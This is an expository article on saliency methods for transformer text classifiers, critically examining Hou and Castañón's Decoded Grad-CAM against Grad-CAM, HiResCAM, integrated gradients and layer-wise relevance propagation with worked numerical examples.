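# Token saliency from intermediate transformer layers: decoding hidden states through the output head and applying Grad-CAM

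## Background: hidden states, gradients and the output head

A saliency map for text scores each word of an input by how much it mattered to a model's decision. It is usually shown as a highlighted sentence, with darker shading for higher scores. SST-2 is a common test set for classifying sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. Hou and Castanon (2023) trained a classifier for this task in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*. It labels the SST-2 fragment "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" negative with a probability of 0.94, and a saliency map would show how much each of the four words mattered to that label.

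Most people would point to "bleak" and "desperate". Hou and Castanon's own method, Decoded Grad-CAM, which computes its scores at a middle layer of the model, highlights those two. Three older methods, which trace the decision all the way back to the input, also mark "and". That looks like a mistake, but nobody can tell from the highlighting alone. The older methods may be noisy. Or the classifier may really have relied on "and", in which case a map without it is the misleading one. (The comparison isn't quite clean either, since the older methods ran on a larger classifier.)

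A saliency map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well its scores reflect what the model used to reach its output, and on readability, which is how easily a person can see from the scored words why the model decided as it did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for conflating such qualities, especially faithfulness and plausibility, their term for how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they could recognize an error from the silly-looking explanation, yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decided. Conversely, if a classifier relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, a faithful map might highlight "and"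 and leave the reader baffled.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could see whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. They also doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, and ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same tension between convincing and faithful explanations in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models. They think the size and architecture of these models make it worse.

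Saliency maps also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't endorse. The words in "not bad" don't contribute independently, and a map with one number per word can't show this.

### From words to hidden states

The classifiers are based on BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the same architecture but trained it longer, on more data and with bigger batches. Hou and Castanon use the smaller RoBERTa model.

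Both models first split the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT and about 50,000 for RoBERTa. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into pieces. For example, another SST-2 review contains "unremittingly", which RoBERTa splits after "unrem". A saliency map therefore scores tokens, although it is easier to speak of words. Each token takes one position in the sequence, and the first position holds a special marker that doesn't stand for any word.

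At layer 0, every position holds a vector, which BERT builds by adding embeddings for the token, its position in the sequence, and its text segment. In the smaller versions of both models, the vector has 768 entries, called features. Twelve layers follow, and each produces a new vector of the same length at every position. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer.

Layers exchange information between positions through self-attention. For each position $i$ the layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ in the sequence, itself included. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector made from the state at $i$ matches a "key" vector made from the state at $j$; they are all positive and add up to one. The layer then takes a third vector $v_j$, the "value", from each position and forms the weighted sum

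$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

BERT does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, combines the outputs, adds them to the old hidden state and passes the result through a small network that works on each position separately. The sum over $j$ is the step that matters for saliency, because it runs over the whole input, to the left and right of each position. After one layer, the hidden state at "bleak" contains information from "unflinchingly", "and" and "desperate", and the second layer mixes these states again.

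*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) uses gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state in BERT comes from each input token. After the first layer, a position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the hidden state there. This share fell steadily with depth, and in the last two layers about 30 per cent of tokens were no longer the largest contributor to the hidden state at their own position.

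In the same study, Brunner and colleagues also trained a function to map hidden states back to their layer-0 vectors, then looked for the nearest match among the tokens of the same sentence. This recovered the right token most of the time, though less reliably in the later layers. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a hidden state can stay recognisable as the one that began as "bleak" while most of its content comes from elsewhere. But a score for that hidden state reflects all of its content, so even if "bleak" is the largest contributor, that alone doesn't justify attributing the whole score to it.

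### Two heads on one body

How a model uses its final hidden states depends on its head, the component on top of them. To classify a text, BERT uses only the final hidden state at the first position, which holds a special marker. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a matrix to get one score per class, then convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. Hugging Face's RoBERTa code replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, which also takes only the vector at the first position as input.

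Any contribution "bleak" makes to the classification must therefore reach the first position through self-attention before the end of the last layer. The class score does not depend on the final hidden states at any other position, so any method that measures this dependence must assign them zero saliency. Saliency scores computed from the final hidden states would attribute the entire decision to the marker.

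The other head dates from before the model became a classifier. BERT and RoBERTa are first trained on raw text as masked language models, learning to recover hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT's training procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaces 80 per cent of these with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. The output head uses the final hidden state at each picked position to score every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the score of the original token. The other 85 per cent of positions don't enter into the loss, so only about 1.5 per cent of all positions train the head to predict a token that was left unchanged in the input.

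People often describe an output head as a single matrix, the unembedding, with one row per vocabulary entry. In RoBERTa the unembedding is only the last step. In the Hugging Face code, the head computes

$$f(h) = U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\mathrm{GELU}(Wh + b)\big) + c ,$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, and $U$ is the unembedding. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The extra steps matter for anyone who hopes to find out which words went into a hidden state. With $U$ alone, the word scores of a sum of two hidden states would simply be the sum of their word scores. GELU and LayerNorm break that rule, so nothing guarantees that the head will decode a blend of "bleak" and "desperate" as a blend of those two words.

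A classifier does not need this head, and fine-tuning for classification normally discards it. Decoded Grad-CAM restores the head and applies it to a middle layer, a technique known in other work as the logit lens. The head was originally meant to take the encoder's final output, which is also what the documentation for Keras' *MaskedLMHead layer*, a ready-made head of the same type, advises users to give it.

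### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Most of the methods covered here start from a gradient. Let $y^c$ be the classifier's score for class $c$ before the softmax, and let $h_{i,k}$ be feature $k$ of the vector at position $i$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial h_{i,k}$ is the rate at which the class score changes with that feature when the rest of its layer is held fixed. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all features at all positions.

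A gradient alone measures sensitivity. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the features, the gradient would be the list of weights, the same for every input, and it would give a large value to a feature that happened to be zero in the review at hand. Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying each gradient by the feature's actual value. Summing over features gives one number per position:

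$$s_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,k}}\, h_{i,k} .$$

Suppose a vector has two features, with values 2 and −1 and gradients 0.5 and 0.3. Its saliency score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7. If the class score were a weighted sum of the features, it would fall by exactly 0.7 when the vector was set to zero. For a transformer, 0.7 is a linear estimate of that drop, and it can be a poor one because setting the vector to zero is a large change. A vector of zeros also may not represent the absence of a word.

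The name Grad-CAM comes from image recognition. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to show which region of a picture led a convolutional network to answer, say, "cat". A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all locations, which gives one weight per feature map:

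$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

If a filter responds to pointed ears and a stronger response raises the score for "cat", the filter's weight is positive and the map highlights the ears. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects in the image. When they kept these values, the map sometimes extended beyond the object and located it less accurately.

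Grad-CAM's weighted sum is exact for networks that average each feature map over the image and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, Grad-CAM's weights equal the network's own weights up to a constant factor, and the cells of the map add up to a fixed multiple of the class score before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In other networks, the weights are again a linear approximation of everything above the chosen layer.

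Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels because later layers carry more of the information that separates classes, and convolutional layers still retain spatial information. Pixel gradients gave crisp images, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the images for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Grad-CAM's maps were coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mainly used, but highlighted the correct animal. On a standard object localization test, the box drawn from the top prediction was wrong in 56.5 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent with pixel gradients from the same network.

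Grad-CAM is easy to use on pictures because feature maps keep the picture's layout. Each filter covers only a local patch, so the top left cell of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the photograph, even after many layers. The 14-by-14 map therefore only needs to be stretched to fit over the picture.

Hou and Castanon want the same benefit for text. They suspect that a gradient traced back through all twelve layers picks up a good deal of word order and syntax, and that scores computed at higher layers would better reflect the model's verdict. Gradient times input can be applied to the hidden states of layer 7 just as it can to the embeddings of layer 0, and it gives each position a score for that layer. At layer 0, each position corresponds to one token, so these scores already form a token map. Above layer 0, stretching the map can't turn position scores into word scores,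 because self-attention has already let every position draw on the entire review.

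## Decoding a middle layer: the method of Hou and Castañón

Hou and Castañón compute a score for each position at a middle layer, then use the model's original output head to distribute those scores among words. The head turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities over the vocabulary. Each word of the input review then receives part of that position's score, in proportion to the word's probability at that position.

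### The case for starting higher up

Hou and Castañón find saliency maps traced back to layer 0 confusing or redundant, and attribute this to information becoming muddled as it passes through the layers. If the lower layers mostly handle word order and syntax, a score computed without going back through them should show the decision more clearly.

Their evidence comes from *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) of about 150 papers on BERT. According to the survey, the lower layers hold the most information about each word's position in the sentence. One of the studies it cites, *Open Sesame* by Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), trained small classifiers to recover such information from BERT's hidden states and found that it was present from the embeddings through the lower layers and declined around layer 4. Syntax is easiest to recover from the middle layers,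 roughly 6 to 9 in the smaller BERT. The final layers are the most specific to the task and change the most during fine-tuning. Resetting the lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT to their original weights does little harm to its performance.

The resetting result is probably the best support for Hou and Castañón's idea, since it suggests that most of what fine-tuning adds is in the upper layers. The lower layers may still matter to the decision, because a pre-trained lower layer may already supply much of the information that "bleak" is an unpleasant word, which the classifier would also need.

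The point about syntax fits their method less well, because their best results on SST-2 came from layers 5 to 8, about where the survey locates syntax. Starting there might avoid some of the word-order information in lower layers, but a hidden state at layer 7 should still contain a lot of syntactic information.

Syntactic and semantic information is also less neatly divided between layers than this summary suggests. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) lists conflicting results, including studies that found syntax in the early layers as well as the middle ones, and semantic information in all layers. Rogers and colleagues were surprised that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) assigned semantic features to the higher layers, because only one semantic task in that study worked best at the last layer. Performance on three others peaked around the middle layers and then got considerably worse. Hou and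 Castañón cite the same study to support their view of the later layers.

Even where the order holds on average, it can fail for a particular sentence. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that BERT sometimes determines a high-level relation first, such as who did what to whom, and uses it to decide something as basic as a word's part of speech. So a fixed starting layer may leave out different things in different reviews. All of these studies also measure what a researcher can extract from a layer, and the classifier may not use all of it. Hou and Castañón present their idea as a hypothesis, which seems right.

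### Scoring the positions

The method starts by applying gradient times input to the hidden states after a chosen layer $l$. For feature $k$ at position $i$, equation 1 is

$$\alpha_{i,k} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,k}}\, h_{i,k} .$$

This gives a table with one row per position and one column per feature. Equation 2 adds up each row and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i), \qquad s_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k} .$$

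The sum $s_i$ is the position score.

Hou and Castañón call this Grad-CAM, but they keep a separate gradient for each position, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradients over positions. Suppose a layer has one feature, with a value of 2 at each of two positions and gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The average gradient is zero, so the original Grad-CAM would score both positions zero. With separate gradients, the scores are 1 and −1, which become 1 and 0 after the ReLU.

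In image recognition, the version without averaging is called HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* because averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it can only preserve or invert the map's pattern of high and low values. It can't represent a feature that counts for the class in one part of the image and against it in another. In Draelos and Carin's tests on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one example, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture.

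Draelos and Carin also prove that HiResCAM highlights only places that raise the class score, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. In that case, the class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the gradients are the weights, and the map displays the terms of the sum. RoBERTa has five more layers of self-attention above layer 7, followed by a small network, so the proof does not cover Hou and Castañón's scores.

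Dropping the average still makes sense for text. At the last layer, only the first position has a nonzero gradient. Averaging would spread that gradient over the whole review and multiply it by hidden states that the classifier never uses. A more accurate name for what Hou and Castañón compute would be "gradient times activation with the negatives removed". On AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics, their layer-0 "Grad-CAM" scored almost the same as a separate package's gradient-times-activation method, as expected if the two formulas are nearly the same.

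Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) use the same quantity in *AttCAT* without decoding it. They multiply gradient by hidden state at each position, weight the result by attention, and sum over all layers. They then assign each position's total directly to the word that started there. They justify this by the skip connection, which adds a layer's output to the old hidden state and so carries a word's own information through the stack. They also keep negative scores to see which words counted against the predicted class. Hou and Castañón don't accept that a position above layer 0 still stands for its word, and the rest of their method deals with this problem.

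### From positions to words

Hou and Castanon want a function $f$ that turns a hidden state into a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, with the list as close as possible to the token the hidden state represents. Their equation 3 states this as a minimization:

$$\arg\min_f\; \mathcal{L}\big(t, f(h_l)\big),$$

where $t$ is the representation in terms of tokens, $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. They describe the probability lists as points on the surface of a unit sphere, which is only true of a list that puts all its probability on one token, but nothing in the method depends on this.

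They then point out that masked language modelling already solves a version of this problem. If $l$ is the last layer, $t$ is the original text and $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy (the usual penalty for giving the right token a low probability), equation 3 is the objective used to train the output head at the positions selected for prediction, most of which held a mask symbol. In equation 4, the head's output for position $i$ is a weighted combination of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with the head's probabilities as the weights. Hou and Castañón interpret each token's probability as its influence on the hidden state. This is a large assumption, because the head was trained only to predict tokens.

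The head's training only covered the last layer, and the method needs it to work at layer 7. Here they turn to the weighted sum in self-attention, which their equation 5 writes in matrix form:

$$X' = A X W_V .$$

The rows of $X$ are the input hidden states, $A$ contains the attention weights, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the value vectors. A layer also has feed-forward networks and normalization, but Hou and Castañón treat it as approximately a weighted combination of its inputs, and therefore treat a stack of layers the same way. They conclude that the outputs of all layers lie in the same 768-dimensional space, and conjecture that the head, after training on an enormous amount of text, has learned a general map from this space to tokens. In their toy example, the input is "big dog", and after several layers the head decodes each of the two hidden states as a mixture of "big" and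 "dog".

This argument establishes little, because any list of 768 numbers lies in the same 768-dimensional space. The matrix $W_V$ rearranges the features differently in each layer, so a direction that stands for one thing at layer 7 could stand for something else at layer 12, and equation 5 would still hold. The conjecture may be true, but it needs evidence from hidden states.

The second mismatch is that the head comes from the pre-trained model, while the hidden states come from the fine-tuned classifier. Hou and Castañón reply that fine-tuning changes the weights very little, and that some training schemes freeze them. Rogers and colleagues cite a study in which most of the change occurred in BERT's last two layers. If RoBERTa behaves similarly, it is safer to assume little change at a middle layer than at the top layers.

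Once the head has decoded every position, the method keeps only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the input. These are the decoding weights. Let $D_{wi}$ be the weight of word $w$ at position $i$. The matrix $D$ has one column per position and one row per distinct token of the review. Equation 6 uses it to combine the feature scores:

$$S_w = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \sum_i D_{wi}\,\alpha_{i,k}\Big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i D_{wi}\, s_i\Big).$$

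The second form is easier to work with. It follows because the decoding weights are the same for all features, so the 768 feature scores at a position affect the result only through their sum. If one group of features favours the class and another opposes it, the method can't assign the first group to one word and the second to another.

With an optional threshold, $\tau$, the method keeps only the $\tau$ highest decoding weights at each position and sets the others to zero. Without it, words with tiny probabilities would each receive a small share of every position. Hou and Castañón report no value for $\tau$ in their experiments, so anyone repeating them has to choose one.

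### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the review "not bad" as positive. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the start marker has a position but no row in $D$.

| | Start marker | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Decoding weight for "not" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Decoding weight for "bad" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

By equation 6, the score for "not" is

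$$0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.70 \times 0.5 + 0.20 \times (-0.4) = 0.33 .$$

For "bad" the sum is

$$0.30 \times 0.6 + 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times (-0.4) = -0.01 ,$$

which the ReLU turns into zero. The map highlights "not" and leaves "bad" blank. Undecoded layer saliency would look similar, with 0.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad", but it would also leave 0.6 on the start marker, where it tells the reader nothing about either word.

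Hou and Castanon also give the method as pseudocode, in Algorithm 1, and it produces different numbers. Equation 6 adds up the contributions and then removes a negative total. Algorithm 1 applies the ReLU to each contribution before adding it, which amounts to

$$S_w = \sum_i D_{wi}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i) .$$

The "bad" position now contributes nothing because its score is negative. That leaves 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41 for "not" and 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 for "bad". The word "bad" was blank before and is now more than half as bright as "not", with its entire score coming from other positions.

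Algorithm 1 can never give a word a lower score than equation 6, because it discards negative terms. In equation 6, evidence against the class at one position can offset evidence for it at another if the head decodes both as the same word. It isn't obvious which is better. A reader may want to see both words of "not bad" highlighted, but highlighting "bad" would suggest that the word supported the positive label, even though the position that most resembles it counted against that label.

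It is also unclear which version produced the published results. The text accompanying Algorithm 1 describes taking the weighted sum first and aggregating afterwards, which agrees with equation 6, and Hou and Castañón's conference slides also put the ReLU on the outside. Only the pseudocode puts it on the inside. Anyone implementing the method should probably start from equation 6 and report that choice.

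The pseudocode also appears to have an indexing error. Its loops run over words $i$ and positions $j$, and the surrounding text implies that each contribution should be added to the total for word $i$, but line 9 adds it to the total for $j$. As written, each position's total is its own score multiplied by the sum of its decoding weights, which is 0.24 for the start marker, 0.40 for "not" and 0 for "bad". No saliency moves between positions, so the result is the undecoded saliency scaled down at each position. The same line appears in Hou and Castañón's published conference paper.

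With $\tau = 1$, each position passes its score to only one word. The start marker passes its score to "bad", because 0.30 is larger than 0.10, and the other two positions pass theirs to their own words. Equation 6 then gives 0.35 and 0, while the order of operations in Algorithm 1 gives 0.35 and 0.18. A low threshold makes the map sparser, but it also makes the result depend on which word ranks first, even when the ranking is close.

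### What the decoding weights replace

Hou and Castañón say that their scores use only information downstream from the chosen layer. We can see what this means from the chain rule, the rule for differentiating one function inside another.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the hidden state $h_i$ at layer $l$, so that the position score is the dot product $s_i = g_i \cdot h_i$. Let $x_w$ be the layer-0 vector of word $w$, and assume for now that each word occurs only once. The layers below $l$ turn the layer-0 vectors into hidden states, and their Jacobian describes how. Its block $J_{iw}$ is a matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change in $x_w$ changes $h_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is

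$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_w} = \sum_i J_{iw}^{\top}\, g_i ,$$

and gradient times input for word $w$ is therefore

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot \big(J_{iw}\, x_w\big) .$$

Without the final ReLU, the decoded score has nearly the same form:

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot \big(D_{wi}\, h_i\big) .$$

Both formulas use the same gradients $g_i$, but they represent the word's part in the hidden state differently. Gradient times input uses $J_{iw} x_w$, a linear estimate of what the word contributed to the hidden state. Decoded Grad-CAM uses $D_{wi} h_i$, the whole hidden state multiplied by the word's probability. It replaces the Jacobian of the lower layers with the decoding weights, and so uses a hidden state's resemblance to a word as a proxy for the word's influence on it.

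A hidden state's resemblance to a word can understate or overstate that word's influence on it. In "not bad", the word "not" may greatly change the hidden state at "bad", perhaps turning it from an insult into faint praise. If the head still decodes that hidden state as "bad", most of the credit goes to "bad". Resemblance can also overstate influence, because masked language modelling trains the head to predict words that fit the context. The head may give a word a high probability at some position because the rest of the sentence makes it likely there, even if hardly any information has travelled from that word to that position.

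The two formulas also treat signs differently. $J_{iw} x_w$ is a vector with its own direction, so two words can push the same hidden state in opposite directions. Suppose that, in the example, "not" contributes +0.3 at the "bad" position and "bad" contributes −0.7, for a position score of −0.4. Decoding can't reproduce these opposite signs because it multiplies −0.4 by a positive weight for each word. It gives "not" −0.08 and "bad" −0.24, even though "not" raised the score for the positive label at that position.

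Brunner and colleagues estimated the token shares for BERT from this Jacobian by measuring the size of each block and dividing it by the total over all input tokens. At layer 6, the median share of a position's own token was 14.4 per cent, and for 18 per cent of positions some other token had a larger share. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends the measure to the outputs of individual attention heads. Like decoding weights, these shares are positive numbers that divide a hidden state among the words of the input, but they are computed from derivatives, whereas decoding weights come from the head's guess about which token belongs at a position.

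Replacing $D$ in equation 6 with such shares would measure influence instead of resemblance, but the signs would still be missing, because the size of a matrix block has no sign. It would also take a lot of computation, since it requires derivatives of every feature at every position. Gradient times input avoids this because it needs only the product of the Jacobian with one particular gradient, which a single backward pass to layer 0 computes exactly.

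Hou and Castañón leave out the Jacobian because they think it adds noise, not because it is hard to compute. They may be right. Draelos and Carin note that in image networks, gradients traced all the way to the input give maps that look like white noise and hardly differ from class to class. A derivative that passes through twelve layers can change erratically with small changes in the input, so a rough guide to where each word's information ended up might be more useful than an exact but unstable one. This would have to be tested, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

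The term "downstream only" applies to the gradient, which stops at layer $l$, but not to the hidden state it multiplies, which comes from all the layers below. Suppose that one feature at layer 7 records whether an adjective follows a negation, and that the classifier uses it. The value of that feature depends on word order, and it goes straight into the position score. Structural information that the lower layers have written into the hidden states therefore stays in the score whenever the upper layers use it, although Hou and Castañón claim that their method leaves out word order and syntax from the earlier layers. The method leaves out only the sensitivity of the lower layers, meaning how the hidden states would have changed if the words had been different.

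### Repeated words and missing credit

The rows of $D$ correspond to distinct tokens, so a word that occurs twice gets only one score. In one of Hou and Castañón's AG News examples, the headline describes a charity chief "kidnapped in Iraq", and the next sentence says she was "kidnapped in Baghdad". Decoded Grad-CAM must colour both occurrences of "kidnapped" equally, even if the classifier used only the headline. The score also includes shares from every position that the head decodes as "kidnapped", so repetition can make a word look more important than either occurrence would alone. This may not matter much for topic classification, but it matters more in a review that calls the acting good and then says nothing else is good, because the two occurrences of "good" support opposite verdicts.

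The method discards the part of a position's score that corresponds to words outside the input. If the head decodes the hidden state at "bad" as 60 per cent "bad", 20 per cent "not" and 20 per cent other words such as "terrible" and "awful", the last 20 per cent of the position's score is not assigned to any input word. Hou and Castañón do not rescale the weights to compensate. In the worked example, the position scores add up to 0.7, but the two words receive 0.33 and −0.01 before the ReLU, or 0.32 in total, so more than half of the score is lost.

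The losses are uneven, which is worse than if all the scores shrank by the same factor. A position whose hidden state has moved far from any word in the review may be very important to the classifier and still contribute almost nothing to the map. This is a particular concern for the start marker, because the classifier uses only the final hidden state at that position, so the marker's share of the total score is likely to grow as the chosen layer gets higher. If the head decodes the marker's hidden state at the chosen layer as the marker itself, or as words that aren't in the review, the review's words receive none of that score. In the example, the marker had the largest position score, but only 40 per cent of it reached the review's words.

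The finished scores need not add up to the class score or any other fixed quantity. The position scores are linear estimates, and their sum equals the class score only in special cases. Decoding then loses some of this sum, and the ReLU removes any negative values. A score of 0.33 for "not" therefore doesn't mean that the class score would fall by 0.33 without it. Hou and Castañón rescale the colours separately for each input in their displayed maps, so the colours can only show which words rank above others in the same text.

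### Cost and other scores

The method requires little computation. It takes a forward pass through the classifier, a backward pass that can stop at layer $l$, and one application of the output head to each hidden state. Only the head is an unusual addition, and its unembedding takes about 38 million multiplications per position (768 features times roughly 50,000 tokens), which by a rough count is a bit less than half the computation in RoBERTa's twelve layers.

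Hou and Castañón compare this with methods that repeatedly alter the input and rerun the model. The version of Shapley values in their tests adds a text's tokens one at a time in random order, records the change in the prediction after each addition, and repeats this for 25 random orders. A 40-token news story therefore takes about 1,000 forward passes. But gradient times input also takes one backward pass, and it doesn't need the output head, so saving computation is no reason to prefer decoding to the simplest gradient methods.

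The method also needs no training or labels. It reuses the output head of the pre-trained model the classifier came from, and it computes the gradient for whichever class the classifier predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. A user does need access to the classifier's weights and to the pre-trained model's output head.

Hou and Castañón also claim that their decoding works with any score computed at a given layer. Using a different score only requires replacing the table from equation 1 and, if necessary, the rule that sums its rows. To show this, they repeated their tests with a simpler score that uses the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the hidden state. Decoding this score from a middle layer helped on SST-2, but results on AG News were more mixed. Newer layer-wise scores could also be used, such as CA-LIG (Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients), from *Explainable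 AI* (2026). Integrated gradients sum the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, instead of using only the gradient at the real input.

The claim seems right as far as the algebra goes, since equation 6 works with any set of numbers that has one entry per position. But a better position score would not change the decoding weights. If the head decodes the hidden state at "bad" incorrectly, the method would still assign the score to the wrong word, even if the score itself were more accurate.

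## Alternatives that trace credit back to the input words

A hidden state at layer 7 mixes information from several words. Decoding it through the output head is a shortcut for guessing which ones, based on what the state resembles. One way to avoid this guess is to trace the credit back through the lower layers to layer 0, where each vector belongs to a single word. Another option is to stay in the upper layers, assume that each position still mostly represents its own word, and use the model's attention weights to decide how much credit to give each position.

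### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input already traces credit back to layer 0, but it uses the gradient at only one point. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the input no credit, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from a baseline, often a vector of zeros, to the real input. For word $w$, with layer-0 vector $x_w$ and baseline $x'_w$, the score is

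$$\mathrm{IG}_w = (x_w - x'_w)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_w}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives 1, which is the actual change in the output. With the exact integral, the scores of all the words always add up to the difference between the class scores for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so the total is slightly off.

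The best argument for integrated gradients is that they don't require interpreting a hidden state. If "not" changes the hidden state at "bad", the gradient at layer 0 includes that effect and its sign. The attributions can also be checked, because they should sum to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the actual input, whereas decoded scores need not sum to any meaningful value.

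Completeness constrains only the total, so a method that gave the entire score to "and" would satisfy it too. The baseline is another weak point of integrated gradients, because nobody knows which vector represents the absence of a word. Bau Lab's *Week 7* teaching notes add that the points on the line between the baseline and the input may not correspond to real words, so the method averages gradients at inputs that don't occur in real text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly for this reason. Users also have to choose a baseline and a number of steps, usually without a correct answer to guide them.

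Integrated gradients also needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, and 50 steps is a common default. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used only 16 steps, but integrated gradients still took 6.45 seconds per movie review on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient times input.

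### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron's share of the score is its relevance, and the neurons below receive that relevance in proportion to what they contributed to the neuron's value. If input $i$ contributes $c_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in a linear layer, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}\, R_j ,$$

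with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4, made up of contributions of 3 and 1, and a relevance of 8. The two inputs then receive 6 and 2. Apart from what the learned offsets absorb, no relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the scores at every layer add up to the output score.

This rule can preserve opposite signs. In the earlier "not bad" example, it would split the −0.4 at the "bad" position into +0.3 for "not" and −0.7 for "bad", whereas decoding gave both words a negative share.

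Attention needs an additional rule because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. It therefore misses a word that matters only because it redirects attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the two factors. In the notation used earlier, where position $i$ collects $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the attention weight $a_{ij}$ receives

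$$R(a_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{z_{ip}}\, R(z_{ip}),$$

where $p$ runs over the features. The values receive the other half. The relevance of the attention weights then continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues note that the rule for the softmax is the same as gradient times input, and that this step does not preserve the total.

They also prove that all of LRP reduces to gradient times input on a slightly altered model. The alteration changes the gradients but no values in the forward pass. LRP and AttnLRP therefore need one forward and one backward pass, about the same as gradient times input. On BERT, this implementation of AttnLRP ran nearly twice as fast as an earlier toolbox.

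A drawback of AttnLRP is that its scores can depend on how someone writes a calculation down. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product of three numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The equal-split rule gives different results depending on which two numbers the program multiplies first. The other methods don't:

| Method | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 | Total |
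|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

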